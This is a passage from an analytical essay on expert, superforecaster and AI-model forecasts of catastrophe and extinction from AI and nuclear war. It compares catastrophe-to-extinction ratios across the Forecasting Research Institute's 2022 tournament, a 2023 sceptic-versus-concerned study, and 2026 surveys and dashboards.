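More capable AI can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio for nuclear weapons falls too. Between the 2030 and 2100 deadlines, the experts' ratio falls by a factor of 4.4 for AI and 3.4 for nuclear weapons. The superforecasters' ratio falls by factors of about 18 for AI and 9 for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons might also become more dangerous, but few people expect them to change as much as AI.

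A delay between a catastrophe and the extinction it causes could also raise the ratio for early deadlines. This might be important for AI, but it probably explains little of the fall in the ratio for nuclear war. Superforecasters spread the probability of a nuclear catastrophe fairly evenly over the century, so if extinction always followed after a fixed delay, that delay would have to be about 22 years to lower the ratio from 183 to 54. A nuclear winter would starve people much sooner than that. A 22-year delay would also rule out extinction by 2030, yet the median superforecaster gave that a 1 in 100,000 chance.

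People may also be bad at estimating very small probabilities when they have no known rate to start from. The superforecasters' figures for natural disasters by 2030 are about as small as their figures for AI, at 0.0026% for catastrophe and 0.0004% for extinction, but that ratio goes up with later deadlines. This may be because asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions have known long-run rates, which forecasters can multiply by the number of years. They have no such rate for extinction from AI or nuclear war, so they may have treated it as almost unthinkable within eight years, then become much more willing to consider it when the deadline was 78 years away.

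Random variation adds to the problem. The 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores have ratios of 10, 230 and 21, which follow no pattern. Their median for extinction by 2050 was 0.002%, and a median of 0.02% would have cut the ratio from 230 to 23. The public's ratio, by contrast, hardly changes. Their medians for extinction by nuclear war are all 1% or 2%, probably because many of them chose whole percentages.

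The median AI expert in 2022 gave figures that imply a ratio of 18 for 2030 and 4 for 2100, most likely because AI capabilities are growing and forecasters are generally reluctant to predict extinction soon. A forecaster with a ratio of 18 for 2030 may therefore fear the same dangers as one with a ratio of 4 for 2100, so readers should compare ratios only when they have the same deadline.

### The sceptics and worriers of 2023

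The Forecasting Research Institute studied the disagreement about AI further in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk and 11 people who were concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, each of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists, whom the organizers expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. On video calls, participants had to summarize each other's views.

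| Group, by 2100 | More than 60% of humanity dies within five years because of AI | AI causes an existential catastrophe | Ratio of medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 32% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Sceptics | 1% | 0.12% | 8.3 |

Readers can't compare these ratios directly with the tournament's 4 and 5.6, because both definitions are different. A catastrophe had to kill more than 60% of humanity, not 10%. The denominator included a collapse lasting at least a million years as well as extinction. Both changes make the ratio lower. With the tournament's definitions, the same people would almost certainly have had ratios of at least 1.6 and 8.3, and perhaps much higher ones. (The exception would be a disaster that leaves fewer than 5,000 people whose descendants recover, which counts as extinction only in the tournament, but few people would give this much weight.)

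The concerned group's ratio is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that its members believed AI would kill everyone. A ratio of 1.6 means they expected about five in eight disasters of this size to end in existential catastrophe. Some existential catastrophes could leave hundreds of thousands of people alive, and the group may also have expected many smaller catastrophes.

Rosenberg and colleagues say that the groups' forecasts were closer for 60% of humanity dying than for existential catastrophe. This is true of the ratio between the forecasts, since the concerned group's figure is 32 times the other group's for the first event and 167 times for the second. But the difference is larger for the first event, at 31 percentage points compared with 20. By either measure, the groups disagree strongly about whether a disaster will happen at all, as they did in the tournament. The factor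 of 167 is the product of 32 for the chance of a disaster and about 5 for what follows it.

The sceptics and the concerned participants largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for such a system. Many in the concerned group started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps.

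The sceptics' ratio is especially uncertain. Their final forecasts of existential catastrophe ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and the mean was 0.46%, almost four times the median, so a ratio of means could be very different from 8.3. During the project, one concerned participant also moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a takeover that would not count as one. That would raise the participant's ratio even if they were just as worried about AI as before.

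Other published pairs of figures have similar problems. Hadshar lists two estimates by the researcher Joe Carlsmith for 2070, about 14% for an AI catastrophe and 5% for an existential catastrophe. Their ratio is 2.8, but this is not a catastrophe-to-extinction ratio as the tournament defines it. The 14% is the chance that AI systems seek power in ways that do roughly $1 trillion or more of damage, which could happen without killing anyone.

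### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, the median expert gave 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These forecasts make no assumption about how quickly AI will progress, unlike the 10% and 15% forecasts for a world with rapid progress.

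The panel's 5% is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, but experts haven't necessarily become less worried. The panel consists of different people, and the 2022 tournament's organizers recruited partly from organizations that work on existential risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports no extinction forecast in its summary of the ninth survey, so readers can't calculate a catastrophe-to-extinction ratio from it. Borrowing the missing figure from the tournament would be a mistake, because the two forecasts come from different groups of people in different years. Dividing the panel's 5% by the 2022 experts' 3% gives 1.7, but that ratio wouldn't describe anyone's beliefs, so it isn't evidence of a sharp fall from 4.

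The institute's figure of 67% for AI's share of catastrophe risk under rapid progress is the median of individual respondents' ratios, not a ratio of medians. Dividing the medians, 10% by 15%, also gives 67%. For forecasts of risk by 2100 that make no assumption about AI progress, the ratio of medians is 50%. The institute could calculate catastrophe-to-extinction ratios in the same way if it asked the panel one more question.

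The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and gives its probabilities with a short explanation. When the dashboard launched in September 2026, it used four models and reported their median. The table compares those first forecasts with the expert panel's medians.

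| Forecast | AI models, September 2026 | Expert panel, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |
| Extinction | Not in the launch results | Not in the survey summary |

The models gave higher probabilities than the experts, even though the models' question seems narrower. In that question, a catastrophe counted only if AI was the proximate cause, which might exclude a nuclear war that began with a false alarm from an AI system. The models' forecasts also varied. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave a 1.5% probability of an AI catastrophe, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

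The Forecasting Research Institute argues that such forecasts deserve some trust because a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. The doubts about what superforecasters' track records prove also apply to the models.

The models also estimate the chance that AI leads to human disempowerment, but that figure can't replace the probability of extinction in the ratio. The launch results don't include an extinction forecast, so we can't calculate a ratio from them either. Adding an extinction question would take little effort, since survey fatigue isn't a problem with AI models, and the dashboard could then show a separate ratio for each model every week.

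In October 2025, Metaculus users forecast a 33% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction from all causes, a ratio of 33, though different people answered the two questions. In the earlier tournament, the ratio was 9 for superforecasters and 3.3 for experts.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ezra Karger compared forecasts of existential risk to surveys of expected inflation, in which professional forecasters have answered questions about the economy since the 1960s. Economists can use those surveys to track changes in expectations. The institute's 2026 results could begin a similar record for AI catastrophe, but the latest extinction forecast by its own experts under the tournament's definitions dates from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
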